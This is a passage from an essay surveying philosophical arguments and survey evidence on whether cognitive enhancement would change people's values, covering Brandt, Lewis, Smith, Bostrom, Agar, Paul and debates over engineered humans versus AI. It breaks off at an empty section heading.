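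The procedure also leaves largely open which values people would end up with. Brandt hoped that people who had gone through it would choose to live under a moral code that promotes everyone's welfare, but Piper argues that they would choose such a code mainly because they were already benevolent. The procedure could presumably rid a selfish person of his fear of dogs and his contempt for plumbers and still leave him selfish.

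### Lewis, Smith and convergence

The philosopher David Lewis used a similar idea to say what a value is. Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a paper he first gave at a symposium in 1989, offers this definition, in which x must be the right kind of thing to be a value:

x is a value if and only if, under ideal conditions, we would be disposed to value x.

Lewis holds that to value something is to want to want it. A thoughtful addict may want the drug but wish he didn't, so he does not value it. Conditions are ideal when a person imagines the thing as fully and accurately as possible. Someone might therefore fail to value a thing now because they can't imagine it properly. Ruth, the bookkeeper, couldn't have imagined following a geometrical proof before she could follow one. Bostrom later used this feature of the theory in an argument about posthumans.

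Lewis's definition depends heavily on who "we" are. Suppose Ruth and her brother both imagine a solitary life as fully as anyone can, and she wants to want it but he does not. Either solitude is not a value, because they don't both value it, or it is a value for her and not for him. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this failure to converge a recurring problem for dispositional theories. Lewis did not assume everyone would agree, and he was prepared to let values be relative if people disagreed.

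Michael Smith was less willing to accept this. In the same symposium, Smith (1989) defended a theory of rightness that also relies on idealised responses, and he thought it could be derived from a theory of value rather than competing with one. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that people have a reason to do something in given circumstances if their fully rational selves would want them to do it there, and that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do there. For Smith, a fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes making one's desires fit together, by adopting general desires that make sense of particular ones and dropping those that do not fit.

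Convergence is a much stronger claim than change. Let d be a person's present desires and R(d) the desires they would have after perfect deliberation. Their desires change if R(d) differs from d. Convergence requires that

R(d₁) = R(d₂)

for any two people's starting desires d₁ and d₂. So Smith needs the extra premise that good reasoning leads to the same desires wherever it starts.

Knowing the facts and having coherent desires do not seem to guarantee that people will want the same things. Suppose one man wants everyone's pain to matter equally in his decisions, while another cares only about his own pain. Both can know all the facts and be consistent. To conclude that the second man would come to care about others, Smith would have to show that reason itself requires such concern, or that the man's desires are less unified than they appear.

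Smith was somewhat encouraged that moral argument has produced agreement in the past, for example about slavery. This is some evidence that people can resolve deep disagreements by reasoning. But people start with many of the same desires, including sympathy and a dislike of being bullied, so their agreement does not show that minds with quite different desires would agree. That might not matter much for human enhancement. If people already share enough of these desires, they could converge even if Smith is wrong about rational agents in general.

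### Seeing a moral truth and being moved by it

Piper asks whether, on Brandt's view, a desire is rational because it survives the procedure or survives because the person recognises that it is rational. Moral realists would choose the second answer. They believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. A person who reasons better should therefore discover more moral truths, as they should in mathematics, and then want to act on them.

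A realist can argue from Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. The man knows all the ordinary facts, including that next Tuesday's agony will feel as bad as any other and that the days of the week are only a convention. If his indifference is a mistake, he must have failed to see that the day of the week gives him no reason to accept more pain. The realist expects he would see this if he reasoned well enough.

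One weakness of the comparison with mathematics is that people can often expose a false mathematical claim by deriving a contradiction from it, while a cruel moral view may be consistent. If reasoning mainly makes a person's views more coherent, it will make someone who starts with cruel views more consistently cruel. The realist's argument therefore requires that people have some further ability to recognise moral truths, and the realist has to explain why cognitive enhancement would improve it.

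In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that anyone who accepts the practical form of the orthogonality thesis cannot regard knowledge and enlightenment as ways to make people morally better. On that view, education would help people who already had good goals, but people with bad goals would be better left ignorant. Aaronson thinks education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and he credits it with widening empathy and helping to end slavery and emancipate women. He grants that a person with an IQ of 180 might care mostly about heroin, but he thinks it usually takes some effort to separate intelligence from good goals to that extent. He calls his view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

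Bostrom's claim about which minds are possible is compatible with this complaint, because it allows intelligence and goals to be related among humans. The complaint does challenge anyone who believes both that learning makes people better and that enhancement would leave their values unchanged. But schools do more than improve children's thinking. They also introduce children to people unlike themselves and give them novels about suffering, which might widen their sympathies without raising their IQ. Aaronson's history is therefore better evidence that education changes values than that intelligence does.

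Aaronson also offers the Second World War as a test. He says that the professors who became Nazis were mostly mediocre and resented better colleagues, with Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions, while the Allies attracted the more thoughtful people by being more moral. The test is weak because many of the scientists who helped the Allies were Jewish and could hardly have joined the other side, whatever they valued. He also says he would have expected philosophers such as Heidegger to become Nazis even if he had not known that they did, but hindsight may have influenced that judgment.

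Even if better thinkers see more moral truths, they might not act on them. Someone may agree that they ought to give to famine relief but have no desire to. Some philosophers think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must be at least slightly motivated to do it. Others think the judgement motivates only people who also want to do what is right.

Suppose that 40 in 100 people see that they should give, that enhancement raises this to 60, and that half of those who see it are moved to give. The number who give for this reason then rises from 20 to 30. If seeing the truth moved nobody, it would stay at zero. And if the ten new givers had always wanted to do whatever was right, they have only learned what that is, so on the strict reading their final values are the same as before.

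Some clever people understand moral arguments very well and harm others anyway. A realist may reply that they do not fully understand the arguments, but the realist then needs some way to recognise full understanding other than by good behaviour. Otherwise, no clever person who harms others could count as evidence against the realist's view.

Moral beliefs could change people's values even if there were no moral truths. A woman who becomes convinced that animals have rights may come to care about animals for their own sake, whether or not they have rights. Moral realism is needed only for the further claim that better thinking would tend to move people's values in the right direction.

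### The dispute over moral enhancement

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, two philosophers who generally favour enhancement, argued in 2008 that cognitive enhancement is dangerous without moral enhancement. They define moral enhancement as enhancement that aims to improve people's moral dispositions, and mostly have in mind drugs or genetic changes that would increase altruism and a sense of justice. They fear that faster scientific progress would give a small, morally corrupt minority better ways of killing very large numbers of people.

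Cognitive enhancement could make the destruction of humanity more likely even if it improved people's values on average. Suppose 8,000 people, about one in a million, would destroy humanity if they could. Enhancement turns half of them into decent people but makes each of the others three times as likely to succeed. As long as the chances are small, the total risk is proportional to the number of such people times each one's chance of success, so it rises by half, from 8,000 × 1 to 4,000 × 3.

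Persson and Savulescu compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, and said it would be "almost crazy" to take part. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, replies that the gains would be far from small for people who live with disease, disability or failing crops. Fenton also points out that humanity might destroy itself without enhancement, for example if nobody is clever enough to find a way to deal with climate change in time. Moral enhancement would also require great scientific advances, as Persson and Savulescu admit, so slowing science down would delay the remedy they want.

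John Harris, another philosopher who supports enhancement, argued that better reasoning is the main form of moral improvement. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), he wrote that much bad conduct comes from prejudice and false beliefs, which education and clear thinking can correct. He worried that a drug that made people unable to choose badly would take away the freedom that makes choosing well worth anything. Harris also objected that people would die if we waited for safe moral enhancement, because enhanced scientists might cure diseases sooner. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, find this objection compelling.

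Harris could be right about conduct even if enhancement changed no one's final values. Consider an employer who refuses to hire immigrants because he thinks they steal. If he learns to read crime statistics properly and starts hiring immigrants, he behaves better, but he still wants honest workers, as he always did. Other employers dislike immigrants first and look for reasons afterwards. Better reasoning might help them recognize that those reasons are excuses, or it might only help them think of more convincing ones.

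In a 2015 reply to Persson and Savulescu, J. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon argued that cognitive and moral enhancement cannot be separated as cleanly as the argument requires. Moral improvement involves reasoning well about what to do, and thinking well partly depends on moral qualities. Gordon and Ragonese describe this as a common criticism. The criticism is more convincing for reflection than for memory. A drug that helped people remember telephone numbers would clearly be a cognitive enhancement, but it would be hard to classify one that helped them question their motives.

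In *The Epistemology of Cognitive Enhancement*, Carter and Pritchard (2019) argue that Persson and Savulescu leave out understanding when they treat cognitive enhancement as gaining knowledge faster. They imagine a detective, Lestrade, whose enhanced mind lets him work out from ten facts who committed a murder. A colleague who takes his word for it may also know who did it, but doesn't understand why it must be that person. Understanding probably affects values more than knowledge alone does. Someone who has only heard that a cheap shirt involves cruelty may go on buying it, while someone who can trace every step from their own money to a worker's injury may find that harder. If so, Persson and Savulescu may have underestimated how much cognitive enhancement would change values, though people who understood the cruelty and did not mind it would still be dangerous.

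Gordon and Ragonese propose giving cognitive enhancement first to researchers who are trying to develop moral enhancement. Once they succeeded, other people could have cognitive enhancement only if they accepted moral enhancement first. The plan relies on the researchers still wanting to develop moral enhancement after their own cognitive enhancement.

### Which idealised self?

Brandt, Lewis and Smith all refer to what a person would want if they were better informed and thought more clearly. Their critics doubt that there is a single answer. J. David Velleman objected to Brandt that there are many vivid ways to represent the same facts, and they may affect a person's desires differently. A surgeon could present the same operation through a film, a table of survival rates or a patient's diary. All three might be accurate and vivid, yet a man might want the operation after reading the diary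 and refuse it after watching the film. Brandt's requirement that the representation be "ideally vivid" does not determine which one the surgeon should use.

David Sobel argued that a person cannot learn firsthand what every possible life is like, because some experiences exclude others. The experience of living in a closed traditional community includes not knowing much about the alternatives, so someone who has already sampled many other lives can't have it. They could try the lives in sequence, forgetting each one before the next, but then they would have to remember them all at once, and it is unclear how anyone would react to that.

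Connie Rosati objects that someone able to absorb so much information would have to differ greatly from the original person, in temperament as well as ability, so it is hard to see why this other person's wishes should settle what is good for the original. MIT OpenCourseWare presents a dilemma from the philosopher Don Loeb that rests on a similar thought. If a theory gives a person only as much information as they could actually take in, it leaves out facts that bear on their good, but if it gives them all the information, it relies on the desires of a superhuman adviser instead of their own.

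Letting people choose their own form of idealisation may not settle the matter, because someone torn between a religious life and a secular one may be just as torn between prayer and philosophical argument as ways of deciding. Asking which method they would choose after idealisation is circular, because finding out already requires a method. Their approval afterwards doesn't help much either, since a brainwashed person may also approve of the change. In a less extreme case, a novel with no false statements might turn most of its altruistic readers into egoists. An altruist would probably regard this change as a corruption before reading the novel and as an insight afterwards.

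These objections challenge theories of what is good or valuable. They do less damage to predictions about enhancement. Even if no version of Ruth is the ideal one, there can be a fact about what she would want ten years after starting a particular drug, though a prediction would have to specify what happens to her in those years.

Imagine two copies of Ruth, both with her original memories and values and both with an IQ of 130. One spends a year singing in her church choir and then a year studying philosophy with sceptics. The other does the same things in the opposite order. Let t be the weight each gives to the customs of her church, from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5. In a deliberately simple model, the choir moves t halfway towards 1 and the philosophy moves it halfway towards 0:

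Choir first: 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.375

Philosophy first: 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.625

The copies are equally intelligent and have studied and sung the same things, yet one now gives the customs less weight than Ruth did and the other gives them more. More years of this would not make their weights converge. If each copy kept repeating her two years in the same order, t would settle at 1/3 for the first and 2/3 for the second.

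A defender of convergence could answer that a very good thinker would notice the effect of the order and correct for it. Each copy could work out where the other order would have led her and settle on 0.5, so that the two agreed. But they would do this only if they thought the order should not matter, and people do not usually think that about the things they love. For example, a man who knows he would have loved a different woman if he had met her first does not normally conclude that he should love both half as much.

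The copies would probably still agree about a lot. Both might want their daughter to flourish, and neither is likely to become cruel. But where they disagree, the original Ruth cannot decide whether to take the drug by asking what she would want afterwards, because the answer depends on which year comes first.

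## Transhumanist claims that posthumans would value differently

Both copies of Ruth had an IQ of 130, which many people already have. Transhumanists, who hope to overcome human biological limits with technology, are interested in much larger gains. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) argued that people who made such gains might come to care about things that nobody can appreciate now. He added that these things may already be among our values, in which case people could pursue them without giving up what they value today.

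### Goods nobody can grasp yet

Bostrom compares people to chimpanzees, which lack the brainpower to understand human ambitions, philosophy or the subtleties of human relationships. He thinks people may be just as unable to understand what posthumans would care about. Human brains are too limited to picture a 200-dimensional sphere, or to read every book in the Library of Congress and remember it all. If they can also reach only a tiny part of the possible ways of thinking and living, some very good ones may be beyond them.

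The analogy shows that one kind of mind can care about things another kind cannot grasp, but not that intelligence makes the difference. Humans and chimpanzees have evolved separately for millions of years and differ in their social instincts as well as their reasoning. A chimpanzee that gained human intelligence but kept its own instincts might still take no interest in weddings.

Bostrom then turns to Lewis's theory that people's values are the things they would want to want if they could imagine them fully. Even if people have no way of getting acquainted with some posthuman good now, it could be a value for them because of dispositions they already have. One can write the idea as

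what a person wants = D(k)

where k is how well the person knows the things they might want, and D stands for the dispositions that turn this knowledge into wants. If enhancement raises k and leaves D alone, the person will want new things, and Bostrom can say that they have discovered values they always had. If enhancement changes D, they may have acquired values that were never theirs. His argument therefore predicts new objects of value without any change in the underlying dispositions.

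Ruth's love of geometry fits this prediction, though it may still be a new final value on the strict reading. A follower of Bostrom and someone who thinks enhancement changes values could agree about everything Ruth does and feels but still disagree about whether her values have changed.

Bostrom's later essay *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) suggests that posthumans might feel entirely new emotions. It compares people today to children who can't see why adults fuss over romantic love. This comparison seems to count against him. A nine-year-old who finds kissing disgusting doesn't lack information, and even the best love story would probably leave him disgusted. Puberty changes his brain and body, and his dispositions change with them. Bostrom says that humans lack the neurological machinery for the new emotions, so an enhancement that supplied it would presumably change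 D as well as k. One could reply that the boy was always disposed to want romance after puberty, but by that standard he would seem disposed to want almost anything after some suitable change to his brain.

### From the pub to the 170th birthday

In his 2008 essay, Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people. He does not try to show that enhancement preserves values, but he tells a story in which readers can look for the point where values change.

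In the story, "you" slowly gain health, intelligence and emotional capacity. You realise that you have held many beliefs without ever considering the evidence, and you hear structure in music that you used to miss. You still enjoy gossip magazines but get more out of Proust. Instead of watching television for four hours a day, you play the saxophone in a jazz band and work on a novel. You used to spend weekends in the pub talking about football with old friends, and now you campaign for political prisoners with new ones. All of these changes lie within the present human range. By your 170th birthday, you have invented new art forms, you play a game that depends on faculties no human has, and you work to reduce the suffering of wild animals.

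| Change in the story | Would the person beforehand have called it an improvement? |
|---|---|
| Checking old beliefs against the evidence | Yes, if they already wanted to believe what is true |
| Hearing more in music | Yes, if they already liked music |
| The saxophone instead of television | Probably, since many people already wish they watched less |
| New friends instead of the pub | Doubtful, if they were loyal to the old ones |
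| A game that uses new faculties | They could not tell |

The early steps mostly apply standards the person already had. The change of friends is harder to classify, because Bostrom says only that the new topics seem more significant than sport to the person who has changed, and the friends in the pub might think that person had become a snob. The story also combines several enhancements. The person comes to feel a deeper warmth towards the people they love, for example, which could come from improved emotions rather than greater intelligence.

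A person could approve of every step and still end up with priorities they would have rejected at the start. Suppose a woman accepts any step that replaces only a tenth of her remaining original priorities. After 20 such steps, about 12% of her original priorities (0.9²⁰) would be left.

Bostrom lists conditions under which someone would most clearly remain the same person through such a change. The change should be gradual, add capacities without removing old ones, and have the person's free consent at each step. The person should also keep their memories, many of their relationships and many of their basic desires. Bostrom does not claim that enhancement would guarantee the survival of those desires, or that every condition has to hold. He says we should not be stricter about technology than about migration, a new career or religious conversion. Religious conversion is a clear case of changed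 values, so on his view a person can survive a large change in what they value.

In his discussion of cognition, Bostrom says he thinks people with a gift are usually at least as eager to develop it further as people without one, a claim researchers could test. A talented musician tends to practise more than someone with no ear for music, and Bostrom doubts that money and fame fully explain this. He imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with books, instruments and paints but no audience. He expects the most gifted would still work at least as hard as the others to improve.

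If he is right, greater ability may lead people to value ability more for its own sake, which would change the weights they give their values. But his evidence is anecdotal, as he says, and he points out that the causation may run the other way. A girl who loved music from the start, for example, may have become good at it by practising for years.

### Agar's objection and the replies

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement, to about the level of the most gifted people alive. He opposes radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond Einstein's intellect or Usain Bolt's speed. Blackford (2021) explains in *Destiny and Desire* that Agar thinks some experiences and ways of living have value for members of one species but not another. Agar grants that people want longer lives and sharper minds, but he worries that by pursuing these to an extreme they would lose other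 things they value as humans. Someone who could live for many centuries might become terrified of death and lose their attachment to the people and causes they now love.

The same could happen with intelligence. Imagine a woman whose mind grows until her husband's conversation interests her about as much as a toddler's. She might remain fond of him, but she could hardly still value him as someone to think things through with. Her disposition to enjoy the company of equals has not changed, but her marriage has lost much of what she valued in it. So even if Bostrom is right that enhancement can leave a person's dispositions unchanged, it might stop them from loving what those dispositions now lead them to love.

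Blackford doubts that humans share enough values for Agar's argument. People everywhere tend to love their children and want their societies to survive, but beyond that they differ widely, and some resent human limits and want to escape them. Agar also expects radical enhancement to create a new species, because enhanced and ordinary people would stop having children together. Blackford replies that this adds little to the argument, since people could lose their old attachments and still have children with anyone they liked.

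In 2007 Agar criticised transhumanism in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal. The journal later published *Human vs. Posthuman* (2007), a set of letters that includes replies from Bostrom and James Hughes, another transhumanist, and Agar's response to them.

Hughes accepts much of what Agar says. He thinks people should be free to value their humanity or not, as long as those who value human limits don't stop others from trying to exceed them. But he worries that some posthumans might remove all their fellow feeling for ordinary humans, or for anyone. He concludes that ensuring our descendants can still feel solidarity will limit how people may change themselves. He therefore does not assume that enhancement will preserve the important values.

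Agar argues that dogs have a far better sense of smell than we do, yet this gives us no reason to adopt their values. He asks why we should then adopt the values of beings with better intellects. Bostrom agrees that we have no general reason to, since posthumans could be mistaken about values or morally corrupt. But he claims that people who examine their own values will find some that only posthumans could fully satisfy. For example, most people want to avoid horrible diseases. Bostrom says that if nobody died of disease and other causes of death stayed the same, life expectancy would be about a thousand years.

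The health example supports him well, but only on a narrower claim than the one about unknown goods. A person who wants to stay healthy at 70 can easily understand wanting to be healthy at 700. That does not mean they already value music that no human can hear.

Agar answered that Bostrom had misread Lewis. On Agar's reading, Lewis was describing the values people have now, and warned against imagining a thing in a way that changes your values. People might acquire new values after a lobotomy, decades of heroin addiction or radical cognitive enhancement, but under Lewis's theory those are not their present values. Agar's example is a drunk woman who wants to drive home. If she fully imagined the drive, she would see the danger and stop wanting it. She has to imagine driving with her own limitations, even if a perfectly rational being might drive faultlessly after any number of drinks. Agar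 compares Bostrom to someone who buys a house without seeing it.

Agar seems right that Lewis's theory does not make every later desire a present value, but the comparison with heroin does not settle the case of someone who comes to understand more. Looking at partial acquaintance might separate the two cases. If people who can follow only easy proofs get a little pleasure from them, and people who can follow harder ones get more, then someone who comes to love difficult geometry after enhancement was probably disposed to love it already. If a man gets no pleasure from easy proofs but becomes obsessed with geometry the day after an operation, the operation probably changed his dispositions. This test does not work for goods that have no simple version for ordinary people to try.

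### Can an unknown good be a reason?

In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019), Vaccari attacks the argument that people should become posthuman because posthuman lives would be better. This argument can move people only if they can see posthuman values as continuous with their own. But Bostrom also says that people may be unable to understand some of those values, which Vaccari thinks amounts to offering them something unknown as a reason to become posthuman.

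He gives several reasons for thinking that the outcome is impossible to calculate. Posthumanity would result from countless decisions by people who want different things, and what people value depends heavily on their circumstances. A capacity can also serve almost any end. He borrows the example of Cynthia, an imaginary woman with great empathy and emotional intelligence, who could be a kind social worker but instead sells nonexistent properties to elderly people. And some people might enhance themselves only to keep up. If 50 people in a group of 100 become cleverer and take the best jobs, the other 50 may do the same without valuing cleverness any more than before.

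Vaccari also considers four ways Bostrom might show that posthuman lives would be better. The first is to compare how good possible lives are for the people who live them, but such comparisons become guesswork over several generations. The second is to treat intelligence and health as good in themselves, but then it's unclear why more of them must always be better, or why a life with more of them must go well. The third is to appeal to shared values, but Vaccari thinks transhumanist values belong largely to educated Westerners. The fourth is to hold that some values are absolute, and Vaccari places Bostrom's use of Lewis here. A posthuman with a very keen sense of smell might delight in the smell of dog excrement, and Vaccari sees no reason for parents today to give their children that pleasure.

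Vaccari objects to a claim about what people should do. If posthuman values are as unpredictable as he says, nobody can promise that they will be better than ours or that they will be the same. He accepts that his objection counts equally against people who predict a dreadful posthuman future. It has much less force against predictions about a gain of 30 IQ points, because millions of people already have that level of intelligence and researchers can ask them what they value.

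People can sometimes have a reason to seek something unknown. Bostrom imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley, until a sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and the sea. The villagers would have a reason to explore even if they could not say what they would find. Still, a villager who climbs the ridge comes back with the same tastes, so he can tell the others whether the trip was worth it by their own standards, which an enhanced person may not be able to do.

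### When the choice changes the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it and also changes the standards you would judge it by. She asks whether someone facing such an experience should go by their present preferences or the ones they would have afterwards.

Suppose Ruth scores her present life at 10 and the life she would lead after a very large enhancement at 6. The enhanced Ruth would score the old life at 4 and the new one at 12. The present Ruth should refuse by her own standards, yet if she accepted, she would later be glad she had. The new life has the higher combined score, 18 to 14, but the totals are meaningful only if a point means the same to both women and the preferences of someone who doesn't exist yet count. Her later gladness would not show that her values had survived the change, so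 a survey in which enhanced people said they were happy with the result would be little evidence of whether their values had stayed the same.

Blackford thinks people have little choice but to act on their current values, but that these values usually include some openness to change. Children want to grow up even though they dimly sense that adults care about different things, and people become parents or soldiers knowing that it will alter them. Prospective parents and soldiers can observe others who have already made that change, but nobody has yet undergone radical enhancement. He therefore recommends starting with moderate enhancement and pausing along the way to assess the results.

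This would help, but people who take stock judge by the standards they hold at the time. The woman who replaced a tenth of her remaining priorities at each step could stop 20 times and be satisfied every time. To notice the drift, she would have to compare her priorities with a record made before the first step.

Tubig and Klein, in *Cognitive Enhancement as Transformative Experience* (2024), encountered a version of Paul's problem while interviewing people about deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain. The participants were at risk of dementia, as indicated by family history or a genetic test, and all were required to have a close blood relative who had lived with it. They watched short videos of hypothetical devices, including some that would improve memory or help the user find words. Participants could usually give opinions about the ethics of enhancement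 in general, but some found it much harder to imagine what being enhanced would be like for them.

Tubig and Klein first took this for a weakness in their method. They now suggest that enhancement may sometimes be transformative, so that people cannot imagine it properly in advance. The finding is early, and a simpler possible explanation is that the participants knew too little about devices that do not exist. If that fully explains the finding, longer and more detailed descriptions should make the task easier. Nobody in the study received an enhancement, so it cannot show whether the devices would change anyone's values. It does suggest that asking people what they would want after enhancement is a poor way to find out.

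### The dispute over engineered humans

Some people who fear that advanced AI would be dangerous have proposed making humans more intelligent instead, mainly by selecting or editing embryos. They hope the enhanced people could then work out how to build AI safely. The plan depends partly on what those people would value.

Millidge (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, argues that ensuring enhanced people have good values would be harder than ensuring AI does. Developers can copy an AI, examine its workings, and return it to an earlier state if something goes wrong, none of which they can do with a person. Humans also have selfish drives, and some are clever sociopaths who hide their intentions. Testing how a set of genes affects character would take about 20 years, because the babies would have to grow up first.

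Millidge imagines that repeated selection might eventually produce people with IQs in the 300s. Geneticists would have to predict their characters from people who exist now. If IQ followed a perfect bell curve, only about 2,300 of the world's eight billion people would score above 175, and about eight would score above 190. There is nobody to study with an IQ of 300, which would be more than 13 standard deviations above the average.

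Most of this discussion concerns whether enhanced people would be trustworthy, which ordinary people often are not. The argument that enhanced people's values would change rests on history. Millidge observes that people today have very different values from almost all past societies, whose members would see much of modern life as a moral decline. If values have drifted this far, there is no particular reason to expect the drift to stop once people are cleverer.

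Values have changed a great deal over history, but that does not show that intelligence changes them. Millidge also holds that people learn their moral values mainly through language and culture. If so, a cleverer child in the same family and town might grow up with much the same values as her neighbours. The direct effect of enhancement would then be small, though the total effect could still be enormous. Millidge estimates that a trillion dollars a year might pay for ten million enhanced children, roughly as many as are born in China each year, and they would presumably transform the culture that the next generation learned from. But Millidge says that people often reject what authorities teach them because they recognise it as propaganda. If cleverer children are better at recognising it, their values might differ from their neighbours' even in an unchanged culture.

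*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply by a writer known as kh, assumes that an entity's values depend fairly smoothly on how it is built, and that people who grow up in present societies have pretty good values. Somewhat modified people who grow up in somewhat modified societies should then have pretty good values too. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the companion website to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly says that augmented humans would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else.

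In mathematical terms, kh's assumption might mean that

change in values ≤ K × change in structure

for some number K. The inequality promises little unless K is fairly small, and kh gives no estimate of it. A psychopath's brain has the same overall design as a saint's, so fairly small differences in structure, or in upbringing, must sometimes go with large differences in values. The bound also grows with every step. If one generation's changes could move values by at most one unit, ten generations could move them by up to ten.

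One commenter on kh's essay would accept a small share of psychopaths among enhanced people, because the others could deal with them. The commenter also thought that enhancement might shift people's goals somewhat, and that studying existing people could provide evidence. For example, if intelligence makes motives develop in unusual ways, clever children might differ from other children more at puberty, when new motives appear, than in early childhood. Researchers testing this would have to account for differences in when children reach puberty and in how their parents and friends treat them.

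Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, responds in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) to people who say that the world needs better values more than higher IQs. Benson-Tilsen argues that people may need more brainpower to improve their values, because judgement and wisdom are difficult cognitive tasks and values themselves depend on understanding. This resembles the hope that clearer thinking makes people better, and it means that some change in values would be welcome. Benson-Tilsen leaves the danger of unwelcome change, or value drift, to a separate overview of methods for amplifying intelligence.

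Benson-Tilsen also argues in the same essay that good outcomes are narrow targets and that most changes to a mind make it worse, which suggests why the danger might be serious. If that is true of changes to values, enhancement should leave them alone or change them only through the person's own reflection. kh similarly distinguishes what people would conclude after careful thought from whatever they happen to end up wanting. A woman who revises her values because she has understood an argument can give other people her reason. If an unforeseen effect of a gene made her indifferent to her children, she would have no such reason, though she might well invent one.

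### Which claims are testable?

Nobody can test what posthumans would value until posthumans exist, but several claims in these disputes have consequences for people alive now.

| Claim | A possible test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Able people want more ability for its own sake | See whether abler siblings practise more when nobody rewards them | Early interest may have produced the ability |
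| A sharper mind still enjoys simple things | Ask about old pleasures before and after a gain in ability | Tastes also change with age |
| Greater ability weakens attachments | Follow friendships and marriages after one person's ability rises | Present methods produce only small gains |
| People with similar biology have similar values | Compare identical twins with fraternal twins | Other people may treat identical twins more alike |
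| Values come mainly from culture | See whether values differ more between societies than between high and low scorers within one | Societies also differ in schooling and wealth |

No experiment could settle whether a posthuman's values were ours all along. Even if researchers established exactly what a person wanted before and after enhancement, Bostrom and Agar could still disagree about whether Lewis's theory counts the later wants among the person's earlier values.

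Even good evidence from ordinary people would be a weak basis for predicting what posthumans would value. If IQ does correlate with valuing independence at 0.2, and the relationship is causal, a straight line would predict that someone whose IQ rose from 100 to 300 would move up by about 2.7 standard deviations and value independence more than 99% of people do. But the line might level off at 150 or turn downwards at 200, and too few people have IQs that high for us to find out.

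## Surveys linking intelligence to values

Researchers cannot yet survey enhanced people about their values, but they can test whether intelligence correlates with values in ordinary people. In *Cognitive Ability and Personal Values*, Anglim and Marty (2024) did this with 15,552 Australian adult job applicants. The applicants completed Schwartz's values questionnaire and two ability tests, one of verbal ability, as an indicator of crystallised intelligence, and one of abstract reasoning, as an indicator of fluid intelligence.

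### More independence, less tradition

Applicants with higher general intelligence tended to value self-direction, benevolence and universalism more, and security, tradition and conformity less. Ruth, the bookkeeper, changed in the same direction when she stopped deferring to her church's customs.

*Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) reports that the links between intelligence and values were all weak. The sample was so large that even a correlation of 0.02 would be statistically significant, so significance reveals almost nothing about a link's size. Intelligence was still more closely related to values than to personality traits such as extraversion. Anglim and Marty predicted intelligence better when they used people's answers to individual statements as well as their scores on the ten values. Two statements that count towards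 the same value may therefore appeal to rather different people.

Job applicants want to make a good impression, which complicates the result. Those with good verbal skills may be better at guessing that an employer would like someone kind and independent, and this could make ability and benevolence look linked when they aren't. But employers presumably also like people who follow rules, and the more able applicants gave conformity less importance, so the wish to impress probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

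Verbal ability was more strongly related to values than abstract reasoning was. Hedrih reports that people who did well at abstract reasoning differed from others only in caring less about security and tradition. Noise in the reasoning test could explain only a small part of this gap. If the verbal test had a reliability of 0.8 and the reasoning test 0.7, a true correlation of 0.20 with a perfectly measured value would appear as 0.18 on the verbal test and 0.17 on the reasoning test.

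There are several better explanations. People with a large vocabulary have usually read a lot, and reading about other ways of life may have made their own customs seem less inevitable. People who prize independence may also read more, and so learn more words. An applicant who grew up speaking another language might do worse on an English vocabulary test and also come from a more traditional community, without either fact having anything to do with how well they think.

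The difference matters for enhancement because a drug would presumably improve reasoning before it improved knowledge. If the Australian links were causal, a person whose fluid intelligence rose overnight might care a little less about security and tradition, but no more than before about other people's welfare. Any further change would come after they had learned things with their new ability, so some of it would count only towards the total effect.

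### Weaker moral foundations

Two British studies seem to contradict the Australian finding about kindness. *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults* (Zakharin and Bates, 2025) reports on 1,320 people who took ability tests and the revised moral foundations questionnaire. Those with higher ability gave less weight to all six moral concerns, including care and equality.

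*People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes two studies that compared four predictions: that intelligence would be unrelated to moral concerns, that it would go with stronger concerns of every kind, with stronger concerns about care and equality but weaker ones about the rest, or with weaker concerns of every kind. In the first study, 802 people answered the moral questions, and 463 of them took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning about two weeks later. In the second, another 857 people did everything in one session, and the researchers published their hypotheses beforehand. The prediction of weaker concerns of every kind fitted best in both studies, for women as well as men.

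| Group of concerns | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Care and equality | −0.19 | −0.18 |
| Proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity | −0.24 | −0.25 |

These figures come from a statistical model that corrects for noise in the tests to estimate how the underlying traits are related, so they should be somewhat further from zero than ordinary correlations. For instance, if both measures had a reliability of 0.8, a figure of −0.25 would correspond to an observed correlation of about −0.20.

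One proposed explanation is that people who reason more react less emotionally to moral questions. People with high verbal ability also scored especially low on purity, perhaps because they are better at arguing themselves out of rules about what is clean or sacred. Zakharin and Bates acknowledge that the direction of causation is uncertain. People who never felt strongly about right and wrong might instead be drawn to abstract subjects and get better at them.

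The two surveys had similar results for tradition and authority but conflicting results for concern for others. More intelligent people gave more importance to benevolence and universalism in Australia, but less importance to the similar values of care and equality in Britain.

### Can scoring explain the conflict?

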